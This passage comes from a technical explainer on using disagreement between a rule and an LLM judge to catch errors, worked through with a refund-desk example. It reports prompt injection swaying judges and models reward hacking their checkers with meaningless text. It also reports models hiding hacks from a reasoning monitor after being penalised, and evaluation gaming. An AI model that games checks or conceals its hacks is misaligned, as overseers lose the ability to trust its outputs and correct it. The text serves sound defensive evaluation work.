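Drift is mostly accidental, but manipulation can also make a rule and an LLM judge disagree. A customer can write a message that persuades the judge to pass a bad refund. An AI model in training can learn to produce whatever its checker accepts, even without doing the task. In both cases, a second checker that the manipulation does not affect may return a different verdict.

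### Text that sways the judge but not the rule

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the case as one stream of text, so text in the case can affect the judge as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. At the refund desk, the injected text could be in the customer's message or in an attached document. The date rule doesn't use either, so if the injected text causes the judge to pass a late refund, the result is a rule-only flag.

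The rule is safe only while the customer can't change the data it uses. If a rule exempts faulty goods and the customer picks "faulty" from a menu, the customer controls the rule's result too.

Researchers have mostly measured how easily text sways judges on mathematics problems, where the judge compares an answer with the known solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of manipulative or meaningless text. The table shows how often several judges accepted three of these kinds as correct.

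| Judge | Prompt injection | Answer explanation | Empty symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.2% | 61.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6% | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 8.3% | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

A model that resisted one kind of text could still be fooled by another. Qwen2.5-7B almost never accepted an injected instruction but accepted one in twelve answers made of empty symbols. Larger models were more resistant only in some cases, and the versions specialised in mathematics did worse than the general ones. xVerify was the hardest of the smaller models to fool. It returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to influence.

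*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers used in training and reports that the rates at which well-known models are fooled vary widely. Trivial text, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. In another study, researchers searched for the text most likely to fool each judge and got acceptance rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

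All these judges are old, and current ones may be much harder to sway. However, these judges were given the correct answer, while a refund judge often has no independent record to check a customer's story against. The figures show that the weakness exists and differs greatly between judges, but a company can't use them as the rate for its own judge.

One precaution against manipulation is to leave fewer decisions to the LLM. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI agents that operate simulated phone apps. Its verifier checks that fixed fields, such as identifiers, exactly match a reference answer, and uses an LLM only for flexible text, with additional checks against manipulation. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. Only 53% of the runs that the LLM judge accepted were successful. These figures measure ordinary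 accuracy rather than resistance to manipulation, but the design also limits what manipulation can achieve, because no wording in a message can make a wrong identifier match.

### Looking for clusters by source

Manipulation by a few customers hardly changes the total number of disagreements. Suppose a group of linked accounts submits 40 of the day's 10,000 refunds. All 40 are late, and each comes with a message written to sway the judge. The rule flags all 40, but the judge passes 30. If the other 9,960 refunds follow the ordinary pattern, the log will contain about 279 rule-only flags and 149 model-only flags. The disagreement rate rises from 4% to 4.3%, an increase that chance alone could easily produce on a single day.

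The group stands out when the company counts rule-only flags by source. Normally 2.5% of refunds get a rule-only flag, so these accounts' 40 refunds should have produced about one, but they produced 30. To find such a group, the company has to log the account, delivery address or payment card with each pair of verdicts, and ideally a measure of how similar the messages are.

Small clusters also occur by chance when there are many sources. If 2,000 accounts each submit five refunds on an ordinary day, about 12 will have two or more rule-only flags, and on average fewer than one will have three or more. The threshold for investigating an account therefore has to depend on how many accounts the operator compares.

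Even a cluster too large to be chance may have an innocent cause. If a courier delivers a week late throughout one region, many customers there will ask for refunds after the deadline and explain why. The rule will flag these requests and the judge may approve them, correctly or not. Attackers can also avoid forming a cluster by using a new account for each refund and rewording every message. The absence of clusters is therefore weak evidence that nobody is manipulating the judge.

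### Reward hacking and the gap between two checkers

Manipulation can arise in training without anyone intending to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the checker accepts some wrong outputs, the model can learn to produce those instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. This could affect a company that trains a refund agent on an LLM judge's verdicts.

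A second checker that has no influence on training can expose it. Let *R* be the share of outputs that the training checker accepts and *Q* the share that the reference checker accepts. The outputs that both accept cancel out, which leaves

*R* − *Q* = (share only the reference rejects) − (share only the training checker rejects).

The gap between the judge's and the rule's pass rates is the share of cases only the rule flags minus the share only the judge flags. The disagreement rate is the sum of those two shares. At the refund desk, the judge passes 97.5% of refunds and the rule passes 96.5%, so the gap is 1 percentage point, although they disagree on 4% of refunds. If an agent learned to exploit the judge in ways the rule could detect, rule-only flags would increase and the gap would widen.

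Huang and colleagues measured such a gap while training a model on mathematics problems. They first tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Rules can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, whose answers to hard problems tend to take more complicated forms.

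To recover these answers, the researchers added an LLM that checked only what the rules had rejected. A small LLM that had not been fine-tuned for checking raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, comparing the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each training run. The researchers then fine-tuned the same LLM for checking. On a fixed set of answers, it caught 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its wrong acceptances fell as a share of the total.

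The fine-tuned checker was more accurate but did worse in training. As a reference, GPT-4o scored the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 problems at each checkpoint, without affecting training. Its score stayed close to the reward for about 450 iterations. Then the reward surged, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned checker accepted. The best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6.

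The rules rejected this meaningless text too, so a log comparing the rules with the LLM would have listed the exploits among the answers that only the rules rejected. But that group would also have included correct answers in unusual notation, which the LLM was added to recover. Before iteration 450, a gap between the reward and the rules' acceptance rate was partly due to the LLM correctly accepting such answers. GPT-4o was a better reference because it could recognise an equivalent answer and still reject nonsense.

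The untrained LLM showed no such gap during training, but when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, it accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find this flaw. A stronger model might have found it, so a small gap is evidence only about a particular pairing of model and checker and doesn't show that the checker is reliable.

### Testing a checker before training

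Developers can look for these flaws before any model exploits them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that generates many awkward inputs. Ray wrote a deliberately faulty checker and a strict one for each of three tasks: arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs. The software ran both checkers on the same generated outputs and logged each pair of verdicts. Outputs that the faulty checker accepted and the strict one rejected were possible exploits.

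The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. Ray designed the faults, the test cases and the strict checkers, so the zeros show only that the strict checkers blocked the faults they were built to block.

Ray then ran a simple search that kept and modified whichever answer templates earned the most reward. When the faulty arithmetic checker supplied the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and the strict checker accepted 76% of the answers. The search needed no access to the checkers' code. In 94 of 100 trials with the faulty arithmetic checker, guessing from a fixed pool of templates found an exploit within two attempts.

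These checkers were all hand-written, so rules can also be the side that is exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose rule checks only whether a model labels the examples correctly. Models are supposed to find the general principle, but some listed the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. An LLM judge that read the reasoning might reject these answers, which would appear as a model-only flag.

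A disagreement in this kind of test still needs interpreting. Ray also ran math-verify, an existing open-source checker, on some of the same cases, and it accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had marked as wrong. All ten gave the right value in ordinary prose but lacked the final-answer format that Ray's stricter checker required, and some developers would want to reward them. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it failed to parse any of them. Counting those 80 as successful rejections would repeat the mistake of recording "does not apply" as a verdict.

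### Rubrics and newly earned credit

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM checks one at a time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. One LLM supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies judged the same responses against the same criteria, but its judgments did not affect training.

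Every 25 training iterations, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited the response with meeting but had not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel members reject. It excludes old disagreements, including those about answers the model could already give before training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at iteration 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by iteration 450. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

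The trend in disagreement is better evidence of reward hacking than its level, since even the stronger judge gave a steady amount of credit that the panel rejected. The kinds of error were less informative because their proportions hardly changed during training. Both judges gave credit for half-met criteria, claims the response only implied, and text that was merely on topic. A reviewer who read individual disagreements would see these familiar mistakes and could miss that they were becoming more common.

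An operator could calculate something similar after updating a refund agent. They would take the saved requests that the judge failed under the old version but passes under the new one, then find the share that the rule flags. This share would measure how much of the apparent improvement conflicts with the rule.

### Staying inside the rule

Disagreement can expose manipulation only if either the rule or the model resists it. The customer with a false damage claim on day 29 never triggers the date rule, and a person who knows the rule can plan around it.

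Keeping the rule secret helps for a while. While the judge decides and the rule's result is only logged, customers learn whether the judge passed their refund but nothing about the rule. Once the company starts refusing refunds that only the rule flagged, customers learn more about where the limit is from every refusal. Ray's result suggests that a checker with large gaps may not withstand many attempts, although a customer who has to buy something for each attempt learns more slowly than a program.

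Models can also find the limits of a rule through training. According to Gupta and Joshi, in one study a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese without being told about the flaw. In another study, 13 leading models acting as tool-using agents exploited script-based graders at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

### Manipulation that satisfies both sides

An attack can also cause both checkers to make the same error, so they don't disagree. This may be more likely when both look for the same qualities. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained models with judges that reason before answering. The resulting models also fooled the stronger reference judge, which gave high scores to the manipulation it was supposed to reveal. The models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

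The rubric experiment had a related problem. When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, its scores and the panel's rose together. But when Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the model from before training, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's responses covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric rewarded completeness and did not cover some of these faults, so a better judge applying it could not correct them.

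Manipulative wording doesn't affect a date rule, but the rule and the judge may implement the same incomplete policy. If the policy doesn't cover customers who return a different item in the original box, a careful fraudster can satisfy both the rule and the judge without any manipulative wording.

### Most disagreements are innocent

The refund company's 250 daily rule-only flags include 200 false alarms, and the judge may have passed most of the other 50 for ordinary reasons, such as a truncated record. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Someone who treated every rejection as an attempt to cheat would falsely accuse a model tens of thousands of times for giving correct answers in an unexpected format.

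The gap can widen without manipulation. Rules reject more of the correct answers from stronger models, so a model may disagree with a rule more often as it improves during training. The reward can also be too high without the model exploiting anything. In one programming study in the survey, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests.

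In the exploited runs, by contrast, the reward rose while an independent score stalled or fell, and the disputed outputs became more similar to each other, sometimes nearly identical. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs had become the same stock phrase. Attacks on live traffic are unlikely to be this obvious, since an attacker writing to a refund desk has a reason to look like an ordinary customer.

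### Training on the disagreement signal

Disagreements can reveal bad work, but training an agent to avoid them can reward errors that both the rule and the judge pass. The company could subtract a penalty from the refund agent's reward whenever the two disagree, or give a reward only when both pass. In either case, the agent gets the same reward for those errors as for doing the work properly, so the training algorithm can't distinguish between them.

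Suppose an agent makes 245 bad decisions in 10,000, with the same pattern as the violations in the refund example. The rules, the model or both flag 185 of them, and both pass the other 60. After training, the flagged ones fall to 18, but the agent has learned to make some plausible mistakes, and both now pass 160 bad decisions. The total has fallen by 27%, from 245 to 178, but anyone relying on the log would think it had fallen by 90%, because the log now contains only one in ten bad decisions instead of three in four.

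Google has reported a similar loss of signal, though it involved a model's written reasoning, which developers often read to check for cheating, instead of a rule and a judge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and separate from any production model.

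Over that run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

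If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded a modest decrease in hacking while the total increased.

OpenAI found much the same thing around the release of o3, according to the post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. When training rewarded hacking but punished a model for reasoning about it openly, the model learned to hack in ways the monitor did not detect.

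The analogy with rules is imperfect. Training can directly change the reasoning a model writes, but it can't make a date rule miscount days as long as the agent can't edit the dates. A rule-only flag for a late refund would therefore remain good evidence about that refund. But training can still change the agent's other behaviour, and a low disagreement rate would then no longer suggest that the agent makes few errors of other kinds.

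Penalising a detected fault sometimes reduces it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers found a pattern in a small model's internal activity that accompanied hacking, and gave less credit to outputs that showed it. The share of outputs that hacked fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. However, a detector used in training becomes a less reliable measure of the hacking that remains.

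Adding a trusted checker to training has similar limits. In another study from the survey, the checker had to run on every second training step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the exploit.

Repairing a checker is safer than training the agent to avoid disagreements, because a repair targets a particular gap instead of rewarding agreement in general. The repair may not fully close that gap. When researchers fine-tuned judges to reject the text that had fooled them, a new search still found text that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Each repair therefore needs new test cases, since the old ones can show only that the known exploit no longer works.

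A company that wants to train on some of its checks can reserve others for monitoring. It might use the rule in the reward and have the judge score a sample that never affects training, or it could keep a few rules out of training. A team can weaken this separation without any training. If it tries twenty prompts for the agent and deploys the one with the fewest disagreements, it has selected partly for errors that neither the rule nor the judge catches. Choosing among twenty prompts applies far less selection pressure than thousands of training steps, but the chosen prompt's disagreement rate will probably still make it look better than it is.

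## How useful disagreement is as an alarm

Reviewing disagreements is worthwhile if it finds more errors than the same effort would on other cases. The simplest comparison is with cases picked at random.

### Disagreements compared with random cases

On an ordinary day, the refund company's LLM judge makes 225 errors, of which 155 are among the 400 disagreements. If reviewers checked 400 random refunds instead, they would find about 9 errors.

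| Refunds reviewed | Number | Judge's errors among them | Share | Reviews per error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 400 | 9 | 2.25% | 44 |
| All disagreements | 400 | 155 | 39% | 2.6 |
| Rule-only flags | 250 | 50 | 20% | 5 |
| Model-only flags | 150 | 105 | 70% | 1.4 |
| All disagreements, after 1,000 more false alarms by the rule | 1,400 | 155 | 11% | 9 |

If each review takes five minutes, finding one of the judge's errors takes about 13 minutes with the log and almost four hours without it. But the log doesn't include the other 70 errors, because the rule made them too, so reviewing every disagreement exposes at most 69% of the judge's errors.

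The last row shows what happens if someone edits the rule badly, so that it flags another 1,000 acceptable refunds that the judge passes. The log still contains 155 errors, but they fall from 39% of the log to 11%, which is still five times the random rate. A team with time for only 400 reviews a day would now find about 44 errors a day instead of 155. All the new false alarms are rule-only flags. Only 4% of those flags now mark an error by the judge, while the figure for model-only flags is still 70%. The company could therefore keep using the model-only flags while it repairs the rule.

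The share of disagreements that are the judge's fault can also fall because the judge has improved. If a new judge made a tenth as many errors of every kind, only about 16 of some 324 disagreements, or 5%, would be its fault. Most of the others would be the rule's mistakes. Reviewing disagreements would still find the judge's errors about 21 times as fast as random review, though reviewers might reasonably complain that the alarm had become useless.

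Disagreement is a weaker alarm for bad refunds than for bad verdicts. Only 95 of the 400 disagreements (24%) are violations, compared with 54% of all the judge's flags and 40% of the rule's. The 100 refunds that both the judge and the rule flag are the most likely to be violations, but they are not in the disagreement log.

### The base-rate argument

Computer security had this problem long before LLMs. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), calculated how often an alarm about a break-in would be correct. If *p* is the share of log records that belong to an intrusion, *t* the share of those that raise an alarm, and *f* the share of harmless records that raise one, then the share of alarms that are correct is

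*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so *p* is 20 in a million. Even if a detector catches every intrusion record and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share drops to 2%, even with perfect detection.

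The base-rate fallacy means ignoring *p*. People hear that a detector is 99% accurate and assume its alarms are nearly always right, but most of them may be false if what it detects is very rare.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most one false alarm for every correct one. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in the alarms well before false ones became that common. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so the exact limit was a guess.

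The same formula applies to a disagreement log if *p* is the judge's error rate. At the refund desk, *p* is 2.25%, and the rule disagrees with 69% of the judge's wrong verdicts and 2.5% of the correct ones, which gives the 39% in the table. The extra 1,000 false alarms raise the false alarm rate, *f*, from 2.5% to 12.7%. The company can tolerate a rate of 2.5% because the judge's errors are about 1,100 times as common as Axelsson's intrusion records. If the errors were as rare as those intrusions, the judge would be wrong in only about one disagreement in 1,800.

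The argument still matters when a company cares about one rare kind of error. Suppose the judge approves a refund to a stranger's bank account twice a day, and the rule always flags it. Both cases are in the log, but only as two among 400. A separate rule for account ownership, with its own queue, would be a much better alarm.

The share of false alarms depends on how often AI agents fail, which varies by task. In Im's customer-service data, the agents mishandled about 43% of conversations, so even a crude alarm would often be right. Where faults are rarer, more of the flags are wrong. A judge that catches 87% of faults and wrongly flags 6% of correct runs, roughly the rates in Ghafouri's clinical experiment, would be right on about 43% of its flags if 5% of runs were faulty, and on about 13% if 1% were.

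### Unusual cases and harmful ones

Axelsson distinguishes two ways to detect intrusions. Signature detection looks for patterns specified in advance, much like a hand-written rule, and tends to miss attacks nobody has described. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual, so it can detect new attacks, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat malicious activity as normal.

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, examines why anomaly detectors were common in research but rare in practice. One reason is what they call the semantic gap. A detector flags traffic that differs from earlier traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Networks vary so much that harmless oddities are common. Errors also do more harm than in other uses of machine learning, since a bad product recommendation barely affects a shop, while a false alarm wastes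 an analyst's time.

Like an anomaly, a disagreement does not show that anything harmful has happened, but it is stronger evidence because it usually means that one side is wrong. If only the model flags a refund for an unusual product, it may just be unfamiliar with the product. LLM judges have made it somewhat easier to tell whether a flag indicates harm, because they can give a reason that a reviewer can check against the record, while an anomaly score alone gives the reviewer less information.

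Researchers have also tried to improve alarms by combining several outlier detectors. In *Feature Bagging for Outlier Detection* (2005), Aleksandar Lazarevic and Vipin Kumar ran detectors on random subsets of the data's features and merged their scores, because an outlier may stand out on only a few features. Charu Aggarwal and Saket Sathe later analysed how to merge such scores in *Theoretical Foundations and Algorithms for Outlier Ensembles* (2015). Averaging the scores cancels some of their random variation. Taking the highest score helps catch outliers that only a few detectors score highly, but is more sensitive to noise.

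If each side either flags or passes a refund, taking the highest score means flagging the refund when either side does. This would give the refund company 500 flags, of which 185 (37%) are violations. Taking the lowest score means flagging a refund only when both sides do, which leaves 100 flags, of which 90 are violations. The two methods differ only on the 400 refunds where the sides disagree. Merging the scores is sensible if the company needs only one decision per refund, but the merged score no longer shows which side flagged the refund, which a reviewer needs to know to find a faulty rule or a weak judge.

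### Misses and false alarms in LLM monitors

LLM judgment has its own tradeoff between misses and false alarms. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured it for 22 LLM monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. The benchmark contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. Some examples contain insecure code or harmful advice. In others, a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading hint, or games an evaluation, for instance by inventing references after learning that nobody will check them.

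Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. On the line fitted to all 22 models, a monitor that misses 10% of the misbehaviour wrongly flags about 45% of the acceptable responses. Half of the benchmark's cases are bad, so two thirds of this monitor's flags would still be correct. If only one live case in 100 were bad, only 2% of its flags would be correct. At the refund desk, such a monitor would wrongly flag about 4,400 acceptable refunds a day, and nearly all of them would enter the log as model-only flags.

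That line averages good monitors with poor ones. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had a better balance than most. All the models are now old, and most were chosen because they were cheap to run. But the tradeoff persists in newer models. In Im's experiment, giving GPT-5.6 Sol the airline's policy reduced its misses but greatly increased its false alarms.

Changing a monitor's prompt mostly shifted the balance between missed violations and false alarms. When monitors had to quote evidence, they missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms on acceptable responses in that category. Adding worked examples to the prompt also tended to reduce misses and increase false alarms.

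Fine-tuning improved both rates, but only for the fault in the training data. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code, its miss rate on that fault fell from 59% to zero and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. But its miss rate on programs that gamed an evaluation rose from 49% to 86%. The trained monitor had become rather like a hand-written rule, very good at catching the fault it was made for and poor at catching others. A company that adds a specialised monitor should therefore also test it on faults it was not trained to catch.

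### Stated confidence and repeated sampling

A company without a rule could ask the model how confident it is, or run it several times and see whether its answer changes. Researchers usually compare such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Neither method reliably finds errors that a model makes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students sampled OpenAI models 50 times per question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller check with Claude models found a similar pattern, with Opus 4.7 more consistent than Sonnet 4.6 but less accurate. Some answer keys may be wrong,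 which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors harder to detect by resampling. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about each model. On all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting captured about the same share of the possible improvement on those problems with or without reasoning.

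Althoubi also cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. It scored 0.88 at detecting errors that changed between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, at detecting errors that a model repeated every time.

An LLM judge that can only flag or pass has even less room to vary. Im's judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so running it again on all 2,160 conversations would have changed about 39 verdicts. When two runs differ, either is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the changes would have exposed about 20 of the 946 errors the judge made according to the benchmark's scoring. The one-bit rule disagreed with the judge far more often, on about 470 conversations.

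The evidence on whether stated confidence beats repeated sampling is mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement with three extra samples was the weakest signal for both models tested, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. All three samples agreed with six of the models' 17 errors. Ding found repeated sampling slightly ahead of stated confidence on 50 questions, but the sample sizes were too small to settle which is better.

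Small changes in wording can also affect which answers pass a confidence threshold. In the same analysis of self-reported confidence, rewording the request without changing its meaning moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, even though the answers were fixed. If the refund judge were equally sensitive, a prompt edit could move 400 to 900 refunds a day into or out of the review queue, at least as many as the whole disagreement log contains. Althoubi found a more serious failure in one model, where a high probability for an answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on.

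### Committees and ensembles

Comparing different models can expose errors that one model repeats. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed a similar comparison, called query by committee, to choose which examples people should label for training. Several models learn from the same labelled data, and a person then labels the example on which they disagree most, because the existing labels leave its answer most uncertain. The method selects informative examples, which need not be costly errors. For example, labelling a refund on which the models split evenly may improve the models a lot, even if the refund is only a few dollars.

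Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed in 2017, apply a similar idea to models already in use. Each ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks trained from different random starting points. If the networks' predictions for an input differ, the average is less confident.

Chen and colleagues explain when disagreement between a model and a "check" model finds errors. The check model has to agree with the original model where the original is right and disagree where it is wrong. A check model trained on the same data usually meets the first condition, but it may fail the second by making the same mistakes. The researchers therefore train an ensemble whose members either get the difficult cases right or give varied answers to them. They treat the cases on which the ensemble disagrees with the original model as probable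 errors, train a new ensemble to keep disagreeing on those, and repeat this to find more. On wildlife photographs, one version reduced the error in estimating the model's accuracy by at least 70% compared with earlier methods.

For a hand-written rule, the first condition is often the harder one to meet. The refund rule disagrees with a respectable 69% of the judge's errors, but after the bad edit it also disagrees with one in eight of the judge's correct verdicts. A maintainer can often fix such false alarms by reading a few of them and editing the rule, but there is no equally direct way to remove a mistake that two trained models share.

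### Head-to-head tests on LLM errors

In recent experiments, comparing different models has generally worked better than resampling one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested several signals on pairs of small open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the first.

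| Signal that the first model is wrong | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model finds the answer's wording improbable | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| First model's answers vary over ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model, asked directly, doubts the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

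Plain disagreement was the best signal on three of the four tasks and nearly the best on the fourth. It also needed only one extra answer per question instead of ten. Asking the second model to assess the first one's answer did about as well as guessing, although comparing the two models' own answers exposed many errors. Larger models are probably much better at direct assessment, but the result is another reason to collect two verdicts separately before comparing them.

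A second model's signals are less useful when it shares the first model's errors. In one pair with almost equal accuracy on trivia, the wording's improbability under the second model scored only 0.42, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of LLM judges were correlated even across companies, which suggests that larger models would have this problem too.

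The two kinds of signal can also be combined. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning and how much further they were from other models' answers than from each other. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones differed significantly more from the other models' answers than the correct ones did. Adding the two measures ranked errors better than self-consistency alone across ten tasks. Both methods used ten samples, but the combined one drew two from each of five models instead of ten from one. Disagreement between models was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. This description fits a refund decision under a clear policy but not a judgment of an agent's tone.

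None of these head-to-head tests includes a hand-written rule. The nearest evidence is Kang and colleagues' finding that assertions can catch errors a model makes with high confidence. This suggests that a rule can find errors a confidence score would miss, but it does not show how many more errors a reviewer would find in the same time.

A company can't answer that question from AUROC either. When the refund rule raises its 1,000 extra false alarms, the AUROC for detecting the judge's errors from disagreement falls only from 0.83 to 0.78, while the share of disagreements caused by those errors falls from 39% to 11%. A company choosing between signals should instead label a random sample of its own cases, rank them by each signal, and count how many errors its reviewers would reach in the time they have. The rule has an advantage in this comparison because it costs almost nothing to run,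 whereas ten samples from an LLM cost ten times as much as one.

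## Triage: finding the cause of a disagreement

Reading all 400 of a day's disagreements at five minutes each would take 33 hours, so the refund company needs to find causes that many cases share. It needs to know why a side was wrong as well as which side it was, because a better prompt might stop the judge from misreading a purchase date but won't help a judge that never received the date. A flag alone doesn't show which side was wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers whose agents OpenAI monitors, treats a flag as a reason to review an agent's actions, not as proof that the agent went against its instructions.

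### Eight causes and a test for each

| Cause | Example at the refund desk | Test | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken data | The payment system stored the wrong purchase date | Check the value against a second source | Data feed |
| Different information | The software cut the delivery date out of the judge's input | Give both sides the same full record | Software |
| Different questions | The rule checks the deadline, while the judge assesses whether the complaint is reasonable | Write down what each verdict means and see whether both can be right | Rule or prompt |
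| Faulty or outdated rule | The policy allows 45 days and the rule allows 30 | Work out the verdict by hand from the current policy | Rule |
| Model error | The judge had both dates and miscounted the days | Have the judge list the values it used and compare them with the record | Prompt or model |
| Manipulation | The customer's message instructs the judge to approve | Remove the persuasive wording, keep the facts, and run the judge again | Judge's input, prompt or model |
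| Ambiguous policy | The 30 days could start at purchase or at delivery | Try to defend each verdict from the written policy | Policy |
| Borderline case | A scratch may or may not count as damage | Repeat the judgment several times | Human review |

Triage starts with broken data and missing information because they can look like the other causes. A correct rule returns the wrong verdict when a date is wrong, and a good judge can fail when it receives an incomplete record. Jiang and colleagues similarly check their supercomputer assistant for failed tools and services first, so that they don't count an outage as a bad answer. They assess how the assistant used its documents only after establishing that it had retrieved enough of them.

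Broken data can also look normal. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß et al., 2026) describes errors that would pass a format check, such as a birth date of 1 January 1900 entered in place of a missing one, or a first name in the surname field. Its examples from the Austrian postal service include addresses in which the cities of Linz and Lienz are mixed up. A reviewer who looks only at the record will not notice such an error, so the test needs a second source.

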